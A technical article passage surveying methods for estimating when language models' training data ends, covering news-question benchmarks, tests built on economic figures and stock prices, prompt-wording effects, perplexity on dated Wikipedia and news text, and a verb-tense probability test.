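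Claude Sonnet 4's later scores also fit poorly with a training stage that ended in February 2023. It scored 1.32 on questions about events in August 2023, above its average for 2021. Its score fell to 0.54 for April 2024 and was back up to 1.21 by November. The rise could mean that Anthropic added a batch of text from late 2024.

Thin web coverage of recent events is the other possible explanation, because it could lower scores without any break in training. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test on new Korean words, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71% on words from 2020 and 41% on words from 2024. The decline was gradual apart from a slight rise in 2022. A similar decline over LLMLagBench's full period would lower the average by about 0.6 points. Splitting such a decline into two equal segments would reduce PELT's cost function by about 39, twice the reduction from the step in Gemma 3 4B. PELT can therefore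 easily find a changepoint in a smooth decline.

Thin coverage should affect weaker models more, and the results are mostly consistent with this. Of the eight models that averaged at least 1.46 before their first changepoint, only Kimi K2 has a boundary in February 2023, compared with 12 of the other 27. OpenAI reports an October 2023 cutoff for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only GPT-4o mini has the February boundary.

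*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) used another set of questions, generated from daily news, and found that the performance of all the tested models declined faster from a different date, around September 2021. It suggests that training sets contain too much text from before then, or that websites began to block crawlers after ChatGPT became popular. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so blocking fits a decline in early 2023 better than one from September 2021. Many developers also use Common Crawl, and a gap in one of its dumps could affect all their models at once.

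The question set and web coverage may both have contributed, and nobody has separated their effects. An investigator can reduce the problem by giving the same questions to several models whose training data is known to run much later. If those models also score lower on questions about a given month, the questions are probably the cause. A boundary that remains after subtracting their scores is better evidence about the anonymous model's training.

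### Testing newer models

As of August 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was Mistral Large 2512, from December 2025. The latest questions concern events of 22 October 2025, so a model trained on text up to mid-2026 could answer even these well. PELT would then find no final drop, and the test would give only an earliest possible date. The team says it plans to update the questions regularly.

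The method itself still works on strong models. Gemini 3 Pro, the best on the leaderboard, scored 1.57 on questions about November 2024, 0.63 on December and 0.14 on January 2025, and the method found no earlier changepoint. The model could answer nearly every question about events before its boundary, so months with harder questions barely affected its scores.

Another public test, CutoffBench, uses sports and financial data. According to Pęzik and colleagues, it marks each answer right or wrong and looks for one threshold. It would therefore give a single date even for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge faded in two steps.

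### Plain questions and outdated answers

To date a 2026 model, an investigator has to write new questions, and their wording can determine whether the model appears to know about an event. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province various places belong to. They counted a model as knowing about the merger if it gave the new province for at least half of the affected places when the question mentioned the 2025 merger. At least 20 models passed. When the question mentioned neither the merger nor a date, 14 of these 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time, and GPT-5.5 always gave the old one.

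An investigator who used only the plain question would conclude that most of these models had finished training before the reform. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question often produced the newer answer, and six models then gave the new province every time. The models probably default to the older map because much more text describes it, though Phan and Nguyen did not examine the training data.

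The questions named districts that no longer exist, which led some models to the old map, but this wording can't be the whole explanation. When Phan and Nguyen used a ward's new name instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 mostly put the new province first. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform.

Stating today's date in the question worked better than stating it in the system prompt. With the date in the system prompt and reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in at least 68% of cases. When the date was in the question and reasoning was on, seven of eight models stopped giving only the old province.

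Naming the event in a question is riskier than giving a date, because it can reveal part of the answer. MiniMax-M3's score rose from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned the reorganization, but hardly improved with a date alone. The mention of a merger probably led it to guess a neighboring province. Even a date can cause errors: Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 began assigning places that the reform had not changed to neighboring provinces, and their accuracy on these places fell by about 20 points. A good test therefore includes some facts that did not change.

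LLMLagBench avoids much of this problem because its questions are about single events. The date of an actor's death stays the same, but questions about who holds an office or which province a town is in have older answers that were once correct.

A model may not show knowledge of an event that predates its reported training cutoff, even when the questions are well worded. Phan and Nguyen tested 13 Claude models, and the four oldest gave the new province at most 5% of the time, however the question was asked. One of the four was Sonnet 4.6, for which Anthropic lists training data through January 2026, half a year after the reform. An investigator who relied only on questions about Vietnamese provinces would have dated its training text too early.

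## Questions about dated prices and economic figures

Economic figures are easier to turn into test questions than news events are. The US government publishes inflation and unemployment rates almost every month, and stock exchanges publish closing prices every trading day. One template, such as "What was US inflation in June 2023?", therefore covers decades, and each new month adds another question.

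### What makes a figure a good date marker

A good marker becomes public on a known day. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) point out in *Total Recall?* that official statistics meet this condition, while other news may circulate informally before a major outlet reports it. The relevant date is the day a figure is published, even if the figure describes an earlier period. The government publishes June's inflation rate in July, so a model that has learned the exact June figure saw text from July or later.

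The figure also has to be hard to guess, and many are not. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for daily closing levels of the S&P 500 stock index and supplied the two previous closes. Its average error was only 0.64% for days after the model's cutoff, against 0.50% for days before it, because the previous day's close is a good guess. But it got the direction of the day's move right only 54% of the time after the cutoff, against 81% before.

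Finally, each question should have a single correct value. Agencies revise many statistics after their first release, and models mix up the versions. When Crane and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for revised GDP growth, its answers were best described as a blend of about 59% revised figure and 41% first release. A model can therefore have learned about growth in a given quarter and still give a figure that is marked wrong.

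Stock splits probably cause a similar problem. After a ten-for-one split, price databases usually divide all earlier prices by ten. GPT-4o's average error for month-end prices before its cutoff was 0.4% for Meta, which had never split its shares, and 36% for Apple, which had split them several times. Lopez-Lira and colleagues link the difference to Apple's longer price history. But the model's Apple prices were also 35% too low on average, as one would expect if it had learned split-adjusted prices. A careful test uses first-release statistics and share prices as quoted on the day.

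### How exact recall is and how it fades

Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o no recent values to work from and compared its answers for January 1990 to September 2023 with its answers for October 2023 to February 2025. The model's reported cutoff is October 2023.

| Figure | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
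| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| S&P 500 daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Monthly change in payrolls (before: from October 2014 only) | 0.00% | 97.44% |

Recall was also better for large companies. For month-end share prices from 2014 to September 2023, the average error was about 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest.

The comparison divides the data at the reported cutoff, so it can't show whether recall had already weakened before then. Crane and colleagues measured the errors of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cutoff was April 2024, over rolling windows of six quarters. They found that for most series the errors roughly doubled in the year before the cutoff. They suggest that text about those months was still scarce, partly because books and academic papers about them did not exist yet. The last window includes the second quarter of 2024, whose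 GDP figure came out after the cutoff, so part of the increase reflects forecasting errors.

The choice of series also matters. For the 2010s, Claude's typical error was 0.07 points for unemployment but 2.6 points for industrial production growth, where it missed most of the quarterly swings. An investigator who used industrial production would see little drop in accuracy at the training cutoff, because recall was already poor before it.

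### FinDendro's questions and controls

FinDendro, an October 2026 benchmark by Qian and colleagues, uses such figures to date a model's training. It has 2,226 US facts from 1999 to 2026: monthly values of 12 economic series, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and Federal Reserve decisions to raise, lower or keep interest rates. It has many more facts per year from 2021 onward because the models the team tested have cutoffs after that.

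For each number, the model chooses among four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. For June 2023 inflation, the options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, and the correct answer is 3.0%. Whether the correct value is the lowest, the highest or in between is random, so always choosing a middle value doesn't help. Questions about Fed decisions have three options.

Qian and colleagues control for easy guesses in two ways. They exclude from the knowledge score the 47% of numerical facts that a model could get right by choosing the option closest to the previous month's value. Because the Fed left rates unchanged in 78% of months, they also calculate accuracy separately for increases, decreases and unchanged rates, then average the three, so a model that always answers "unchanged" scores one third. After both controls, 1,340 facts count toward the score, and random guessing would score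 about 0.27. A model can still do better than that by extending a trend, and GPT-5 got about a third of the facts right even after its knowledge appeared to end.

### The midpoint rule

LLMLagBench searches for changepoints in news scores, but FinDendro uses a simpler rule. Let *B* be a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020, which it should know well, and *C* the chance level. The threshold is halfway between them:

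threshold = *C* + ½(*B* − *C*)

The model's knowledge ends in the last quarter for which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold.

Qian and colleagues don't publish the values of *B*, but their other results imply that GPT-5 answered about 85% of the facts correctly up to its boundary. If *B* is about 0.85, the threshold is 0.27 + ½ × 0.58 = 0.56. As an invented example, suppose GPT-5 scored 0.85 on the second quarter of 2024, 0.70 on the third and 0.33 on the fourth. The average for the second and third quarters is 0.78, above the threshold, and the average for the third and fourth is 0.52, below it. GPT-5's knowledge would therefore end in the third quarter.

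The averaging can also make the date too late. If the third-quarter score were 0.85, its average with the fourth-quarter score would be 0.59, and the rule would place the boundary in the fourth quarter, even though the model had learned nothing about that quarter.

From 2021 onward, about 29 facts per quarter count toward the score, so each two-quarter average depends on about 58 answers and has a sampling error of roughly 13 percentage points in either direction. GPT-5's fall from about 0.85 to 0.33 is far larger than that, but a weaker model might cross its threshold by chance.

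### Boundaries for four models

The table also shows where each model stops claiming knowledge, which Qian and colleagues define as the last quarter in which the share of facts the model claims to know stays above half its 2015 to 2020 level.

| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | none |
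| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5's boundary matches its reported cutoff. DeepSeek-V3.2 has no reported cutoff, so it is the closest to a real case of dating an unknown model. Its result, the third quarter of 2024, is plausible because the news scores of three earlier DeepSeek models last dropped in July 2024.

Llama's boundary is ten quarters before its reported cutoff, but a change in the mix of questions may explain part of the gap. Fed decisions make up about 40% of the counted facts before 2021 and about 10% afterward. Llama answered 32% of the questions on economic series correctly, against 43% overall, so it probably did much better on Fed decisions. With fewer Fed questions, its score could fall in 2021 even if its knowledge stayed the same. Qian and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, which would not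 apply if they held the mix constant when they averaged.

Placing the threshold a third of the way up from chance, instead of halfway, moved the boundaries of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most one quarter. The gap between the end of knowledge and the end of claims stayed at six to seven quarters for Llama, but grew from one quarter to six for GPT-4o. Thresholds closer to chance gave unstable dates.

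Qian and colleagues tested the rule on 11 models with known training cutoffs. The models came from three families, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, whose developers used only text from before a fixed year. These models are small, and many chose the first option whatever the question, so the team instead compared the probabilities they gave to each option. Accuracy stayed between 0.25 and 0.30 before and after the cutoffs, with no detectable drop. The models had learned too few of the figures for the test to work, so the rule still has not been validated against known training data.

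### Correct answers that models call guesses

GPT-5 answered 76% of the counted facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. The gap was widest for share prices, where it was right 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer 5% of the time. It said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the correct figure, $55.51, as a guess. Small models can instead overstate their knowledge. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B claimed to know about 70% of the facts but got fewer than 40% right.

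Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date lowered its accuracy only from 76% to 75%. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, found a similar problem with forecasts. They gave models a set of economic statistics, told them to ignore everything after an early cutoff, and changed only the stated current date. A model that followed the instruction should have made the same forecasts each time, but none of the tested models did.

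When a model is free to refuse, the placement of an instruction to ignore later knowledge can affect how often it does. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no knowledge from after 2010, then asked it about GDP growth after that date. When the instruction was only in the system prompt, the model refused one of 51 questions, and 98% of its answers were right about whether growth was above or below 2.5%. When the instruction was only in the user's message, it refused 32 of 50. A provider's hidden instruction may therefore conceal less of what a model knows than the same instruction from a user, though this test covered only one model and one data series.

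### Repeated sampling in HindsightBench

HindsightBench, which Jia released in July 2026, asks a model what the stock market did after a given month and supplies only the date. It asks most models about each month 20 times, with random variation in the answers switched on. The effective cutoff is the last month for which more than 10% of the answers, or at least three out of 20, give an outcome.

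This measure would never show a cutoff for a model that guesses every time, so Jia checks whether the outcomes a model gives for earlier months are right more often than chance. Of the 15 models tested, three small Llama models failed, with 43% to 50% correct, and Jia reports no cutoff for them. The check is fairly lenient because stocks rise in most months, so a model that always answered "up" could score above 50%.

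The other 12 models had cutoffs between December 2023 and October 2025. Seven of them also have a reported cutoff:

| Model | Measured cutoff | Reported cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2024 | January 2025 | 8 months early |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2024 | January 2025 | 7 months early |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2025 | December 2025 | 6 months early |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | February 2025 | 4 months early |
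| Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months early |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | none |
| GPT-5.4-mini | September 2025 | August 2025 | 1 month late |

Fading recall would produce early dates like these, and so would caution about recent months, because the measure depends on how often the model offers an outcome.

The 0.1 threshold is a convention. Moving it between 0.05 and 0.2 changed the estimated cutoff by at most one month for nine of the 12 models, but by nine months for Kimi K2.6. Reducing the randomness of the answers moved one model's estimated cutoff by four months.

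Jia also ran the same Qwen3.6-27B weights at three levels of numerical precision. Providers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, and an outsider usually can't tell. In this one model, precision changed an audit result called the date-trigger effect. This effect is how much more pessimistic the model becomes about crisis months, compared with calm ones, when the prompt includes the date. It was 19.3 percentage points at 8-bit precision, 17.2 at 4-bit and 5.6 at 16-bit. The measured knowledge cutoff moved by no more than a month across the three levels.

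### Boundaries for models released in 2026

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to newer models. It has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, half in Chinese about China and half in English about the United States. The mix of topics is the same every month, which avoids the problem with FinDendro's Fed decisions. Li, Wan and colleagues first test whether accuracy falls at all, then fit a high level, a straight decline and a low level to the monthly scores. Their boundary is the first month at the low level, so it should come just after a model's knowledge ends.

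The range in the table covers the middle 90% of the dates from repeating the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the questions.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Boundary | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
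| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | none | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | none | April 2025 | February to July 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | none | December 2025 | February 2025 to January 2026 |

A cutoff at the end of April would make May the first low month for GPT-6 Astra, so the June boundary is only a month late. GPT-5.6 Sol's boundary is harder to interpret because June was the latest date the method could return. The test window ended in July 2026, the month the model was released, and the fit requires at least two low months. When Li and colleagues required three, the boundary moved by a month.

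The two Qwen3.5 models came out within days of each other, but their boundaries are eight months apart. The wide range for the 122B model includes the other model's date, so the difference is only weak evidence that their training data ended at different times. The test detected no decline for Qwen3.5-4B, which is smaller than both.

The estimated date also depends on the topic of the questions. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the boundary was March 2026 for questions about market movements, June for industry news and August for economic policy. Questions about individual assets showed no decline.

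## Reading dates from word probabilities

Small models have often learned too few facts for tests like FinDendro and FinCutBench to date them. But even a model with a billion parameters has learned a great deal about how people write, and the probabilities it gives to words in ordinary text can show roughly when its training text was written. One test compares how well the model predicts versions of the same document from different months. Another checks which verb tense the model predicts after a given year. Both tests need the model's probabilities for words the investigator chooses, which usually requires having the weights.

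### Perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Perplexity combines the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next. By the standard definition, used for example in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025), the perplexity of a text of *t* tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₜ)/*t*)

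where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* given all the tokens before it. Suppose a sentence about a city's mayor has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01 to the power −1/4, or about 3.2. The model does as well as if it had to choose among roughly three equally likely tokens each time.

Then the city elects a new mayor, and an editor replaces the last token with her name. If the model gives her name a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 10. But in a passage of 512 tokens, the same edit would raise perplexity by only about 0.9%, so a dating test has to average over many documents.

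A model's absolute perplexity is of little use for dating its training. *When to Review* (2026) notes that perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so figures from different model families aren't comparable. In the same paper, continued pretraining nearly tripled a model's perplexity on Wikipedia facts, whether or not the facts had changed between two snapshots. Dating tests therefore measure how one model's perplexity varies with the date of the text.

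### Why later text is harder to predict

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse models predict text written after their training data ends. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a control model on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on other articles from those two years. The first model's perplexity was higher than the control's by 6% on one news collection, 16% on another and 8% on scientific abstracts, and the gap grew with the age of its training data.

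The control was necessary because documents from some months are longer, and longer documents raise perplexity regardless of what the model has learned. A plot of one model's perplexity by month can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its training.

The gap grew fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. For words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", the older model's perplexity was about 110, against 22 for all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article. The second time, it was 76 if the first mention was still in the text available to the model, because the model could copy it. Most of the signal is therefore in first mentions, so scoring the openings of many articles is likely to work better than scoring a few long ones.

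### The Wikipedia test

Cheng and colleagues turned this effect into a way to date models. They scored the same documents at different dates, so differences between topics matter much less. They started from the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles, dropped about 100 that did not exist in 2016, and collected each of the others as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023. That makes 85 versions of each article. The test has four steps:

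1. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
2. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest. This removes accidents, such as an article that an editor replaced with a redirect for a month.
3. Rescale the monthly averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
4. Take the lowest month as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

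For example, if the averages for three months were 8.4, 8.1 and 8.3, the rescaled values would be 1, 0 and 0.67, and the second month would be the effective cutoff.

Rescaling allows models with different tokenizers to be plotted together, but it hides how deep the dip is. A curve that varies by 0.1% fills the same range as one that varies by 10%, and even a curve that is mostly noise has a lowest month. An investigator should therefore also look at the unscaled averages. Cheng and colleagues recommend reading a broad minimum as a range of dates.

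### Which version each model matched

| Model | Wikipedia copy in the training data | Latest web data | Best-matching version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | 2020 | between 2017 and 2020 |
| Falcon-RW | none | February 2023 | about January 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | January 2023 | mid-2019 |
| OLMo | March 2023 | June 2023 | early 2020 |

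The method worked best on Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Their perplexity has a sharp minimum in March 2020, the month of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. But the Pile's makers gave that copy triple weight. In a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, without the extra weight, the sharp minimum disappeared and the best match moved earlier.

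The other models matched versions about three years older than their newest data, or almost four for RedPajama, because older copies of the articles outnumbered recent ones. Falcon-RW's developers excluded wikipedia.org from its training data, but the test still returned a date because other websites carry copies of Wikipedia articles. Falcon-RW's curve reaches its minimum in January 2020, but it is low and nearly flat from late 2019 to early 2021.

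Cheng and colleagues also tried the method on three models whose training data is private, which makes them the most like an anonymous model of the models they tested. LLaMA-2 and Mistral matched Wikipedia versions from long before their release, while Google's Gemma matched versions from about 2021. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article by OLMo's developer, Ai2, team member Marc Marone says the researchers could not verify these results as they had for OLMo.

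Two further checks suggest that the test is practical. The curves for larger and smaller versions of Pythia and LLaMA had their minimum in the same place, though those for the smaller versions were noisier. When the team repeated the test on RedPajama, LLaMA and OLMo with fewer articles, the effective cutoffs stayed the same with as few as 100, but the curves became unreliable at 50. The original article versions end in April 2023, so an investigator testing a 2026 model has to collect newer ones from Wikipedia's page histories. A few hundred articles may be enough.

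Different sizes of the same model do not always yield the same date, however. When van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to newer models, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters best matched November 2020, and the three-billion version best matched May 2019, although Meta reports a December 2023 cutoff for both.

### News articles and the need for a control

Most web pages don't change month by month as Wikipedia does. Cheng and colleagues built a second test for text that is published once and left unchanged, using 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. The test ends in July 2020 because Common Crawl removed the newspaper's articles from its recent dumps. They scored the first 256 tokens of each article. Because each month has different articles, a cutoff appears as a lasting rise in perplexity in the months after it.

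Perplexity rose in early 2020 for every model tested, just when the last Common Crawl text in the Pile ends. The rise may reflect the end of the training data, but the coronavirus also took over the news then, and unfamiliar subject matter could raise perplexity by itself. All the models' web data ended before 2021, so none of them could serve as a control. If a model trained through 2023 predicted the spring 2020 articles as easily as earlier ones, the end of the training data would be the better explanation.

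Two studies of models trained on historical text did use modern models for comparison. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on English text from 1700 to 1913. They then scored descriptions of 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. To compare models with different tokenizers, they divided by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens:

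bits per byte = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₜ) / length in bytes

The four-token sentence about the first mayor comes to 6.6 bits, or 0.33 bits per byte if it is 20 bytes long. The average began to rise around the cutoff for three historical models and stayed higher afterward. For Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, it stayed flat and fell slightly for recent decades, so the rise is unlikely to come from the descriptions themselves.

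A rise at the right date doesn't rule out later training text. The 1913 model could describe a few later events. Luo and colleagues traced two of them, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running series that the catalogue had dated by the year each series began. A few such volumes hardly change an average over hundreds of events, so word probabilities can show where most of the text ends but miss the latest of it. Questions about single events are better for detecting that later text.

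The rise can also begin too early. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on Chinese books chosen as written before 1840 and tested it on court annals that historians compiled in the twentieth century. Liu divided the model's bits per character by those of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model, for each decade the annals describe:

| Events of the | Ratio to the modern model |
|---|---|
| 1770s | 0.88 |
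| 1790s | 0.95 |
| 1820s | 1.04 |
| 1830s | 1.10 |
| 1840s | 1.20 |
| 1850s | 1.31 |

The ratio climbs for decades, with no step at 1840. Liu puts the real boundary nearer 1820, because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of the training text end there. Officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856.

To check this explanation, Liu trained two smaller models on the same books, but added the later court records and some later books to one model's training text. These additions made up 2.7% of that text. The two models' results differed by at most 2% in every decade up to the 1810s, by 7% in the 1820s, and by 10% to 20% from the 1840s on. So the measure depends on how much text about a period a model was trained on, and such text can appear years later. A similar delay may explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled economic figures less well for the year before its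 cutoff.

Liu also ran a Chinese model with a different training history and no known cutoff, and its curve began to rise in the 1820s too. Liu concludes that an investigator can't date a model from the shape of its curve alone. Comparing the unknown model with a model whose training data is known, on the same text, would give more reliable evidence.

The probability of one word can sometimes reveal more than any average. Liu's first training set was also supposed to stop at 1840 but contained thousands of mentions of later reigns. Liu gave the model trained on it a list of the dynasty's reign names up to the one current in 1840. The model's most likely next character was the first character of the next reign's name, though that reign began in 1851. After Liu rebuilt the training set, that character fell to 203rd place. None of Liu's other tests detected the late text in the first model.

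### The verb-tense test

Van Adrichem and colleagues also use the probabilities of a single next word. They give the model the words "In [year] there" with different years. After "In 1960 there", the next word is likely to be "was" or "were". After a year in the future, it is likely to be "is", "are" or "will". Their estimate is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more likely than the past forms.

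Suppose a model gave these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | was + were | is + are + will |
|---|---|---|
| In 2021 there | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| In 2022 there | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| In 2023 there | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| In 2024 there | 0.19 | 0.74 |

The past forms still lead for 2022 but not for 2023, so the tense-based year is 2023. A finer version of the test adds a month to the prompt. For each of the 13 base models in the main comparison, the five verbs received over 90% of the probability on average. The team counts present and future forms together because English often uses the present for the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

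The test works because writers use the past tense for years that are over. In text written in 2023, sentences about 2024 are nearly all predictions, and sentences about 2019 are nearly all in the past tense. The year before the data ends is less clear-cut. If the data ends in December 2023, text written up to the end of 2022 describes that year in the present or future tense, and only one further year of text describes it in the past tense. That could make the estimate a year too early.

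OLMo 2's training data lets us check that the tense comes from the text. Its developers pretrained it in two stages, first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. The team counted which verbs directly followed "In [year] there" in samples from each stage and applied the same rule to the counts, which gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The smaller second stage was enough to move the models' own tense-based estimates by two years, from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller OLMo 2 model and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger one. The estimates then stayed about the same through post-training.

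The wording of the prompt matters little. The shift from past to present tense also appeared with six other prompts and in twelve sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2022" and "The mood is celebratory in 2022". But replacing the year with an event did not work. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo 2 models still favored the past tense, although those Games took place in 2026 and the training data ended in 2023.

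Testing the models on facts worked no better. The team had the OLMo 2 base models complete sentences about 18 facts, such as the most recent Olympic host or Nobel laureate, each worded three ways. The models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff in 4% of the sentences and an earlier one in 81%. For models this small, verb tense is a much better guide to the date than recall of the latest winners.

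The test needs only the relative probabilities of a few words, so an investigator without the weights could in principle estimate them by having a hosted model continue the phrase many times and counting how often each verb appears. But chat assistants answer a prompt instead of continuing it, and even with the weights, the team had to reword the prompt as an instruction for post-trained models. They did not try the sampling approach.

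### Accuracy on 13 base models

The table compares both versions of the tense test with the Wikipedia test.

| Model | End of training data | Wikipedia test | Tense test, by year | Tense test, by month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 |
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
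| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 | November 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 2022 | January 2023 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | January or February 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 | January 2029 |
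| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 2022 | April 2023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 | April 2023 |

On average, the yearly version of the tense test missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years, the monthly version by 0.75 years and the Wikipedia test by 2.71 years. The yearly version's estimate was too early for eight models, right for four and too late for one.

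More than half of the monthly version's total error comes from OLMo 2 7B, which it dated five years too late. Van Adrichem and colleagues don't explain this error. The average error for the other 12 models is about 4.7 months. An investigator who didn't know OLMo 2 7B's cutoff could still have noticed the problem, because the two versions of the test gave dates that differed by five calendar years for this model and by at most two for any other.

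The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Wikipedia test, which Cheng and colleagues built to find the version of a resource that a model matches best, whatever else the model saw later. March 2020 is exactly right for the Wikipedia text in the Pile, yet it counts here as a six-month error. The two approaches' errors are fairly close on the Pile models, where the monthly tense estimates miss by two to four months. The large difference comes from the eight newer models, where the Wikipedia test is at least three years early. The test is therefore a poor way to find when training data ended, but it can still show how out of date a model's copy of a particular source is.

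The Wikipedia dates for the Pythia models also need some caution. The team ran the tense test on the deduplicated models but took the Wikipedia dates from the earlier paper's main plot, which appears to show the ordinary models. According to the earlier paper's results, deduplicated Pythia should match a version of Wikipedia from before March 2020.

The averages are less reliable than a sample of 13 models would suggest. Five of the models were trained on the Pile, three belong to the Llama 3 family and two are OLMo 2, so the comparison covers only about six separate training datasets. None of these datasets extends past December 2023.

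Even the correct dates are uncertain by a few months. Cheng and colleagues give June 2023 as the end of OLMo's web data and January 2023 as the end of RedPajama's, while Van Adrichem and colleagues give February or March 2023 for OLMo and June 2023 for RedPajama. The yearly version's score also compares only calendar years, so an estimate of 2020 counts as exact for data that ended in September 2020.

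### Changing the tense-based year

The tense-based year is harder to change than the year a model states. When van Adrichem and colleagues put years from 1900 to 2250 in OLMo 2 1B's system prompt, its tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030.

Some newer assistants followed the prompt more often. The tense-based year exactly matched the prompted year for 53% of the targets with Qwen3.5-27B and 40% with Gemma 3 4B, but for less than 1% with Qwen3.5-4B. An investigator who has the weights should therefore run the test with an empty system prompt.

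The team also tried three changes to the weights of OLMo 2 1B. The first was the fine-tuning on shifted years that had changed the model's stated year. The second was an edit to a small part of the weights to change the stated year. The third, in a separate experiment, was an edit to change which tense goes with which year. The table gives the tense-based year after each change.

| Target year | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Editing the stated year | Editing the tense |
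|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2022 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2040 | 2020 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2050 | 2022 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2022 | 2020 | 2223 |

Fine-tuning toward 2017 or 1988 did not move the tense-based year below 2020. Fine-tuning toward later years moved it forward by up to about three decades, but with a target of 2223 it fell back to 2022. Backdated post-training is therefore unlikely to hide a late pretraining date from this test, but examples with later dates could make a model look newer than it is.

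Editing the stated year moved it exactly to all eight targets, while the tense-based year stayed between 2020 and 2023. Editing the tense brought the tense-based year within six years of every target, and the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. The team's study of OLMo 2 7B suggests why the two can be changed separately. They found a single direction in the model's internal activity, at the last token of the year, that controls the tense. When they copied its value from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, the predicted tense changed to match the first prompt's year. They found no consistent location for the stated year, which depended on different tokens and layers in different prompts.

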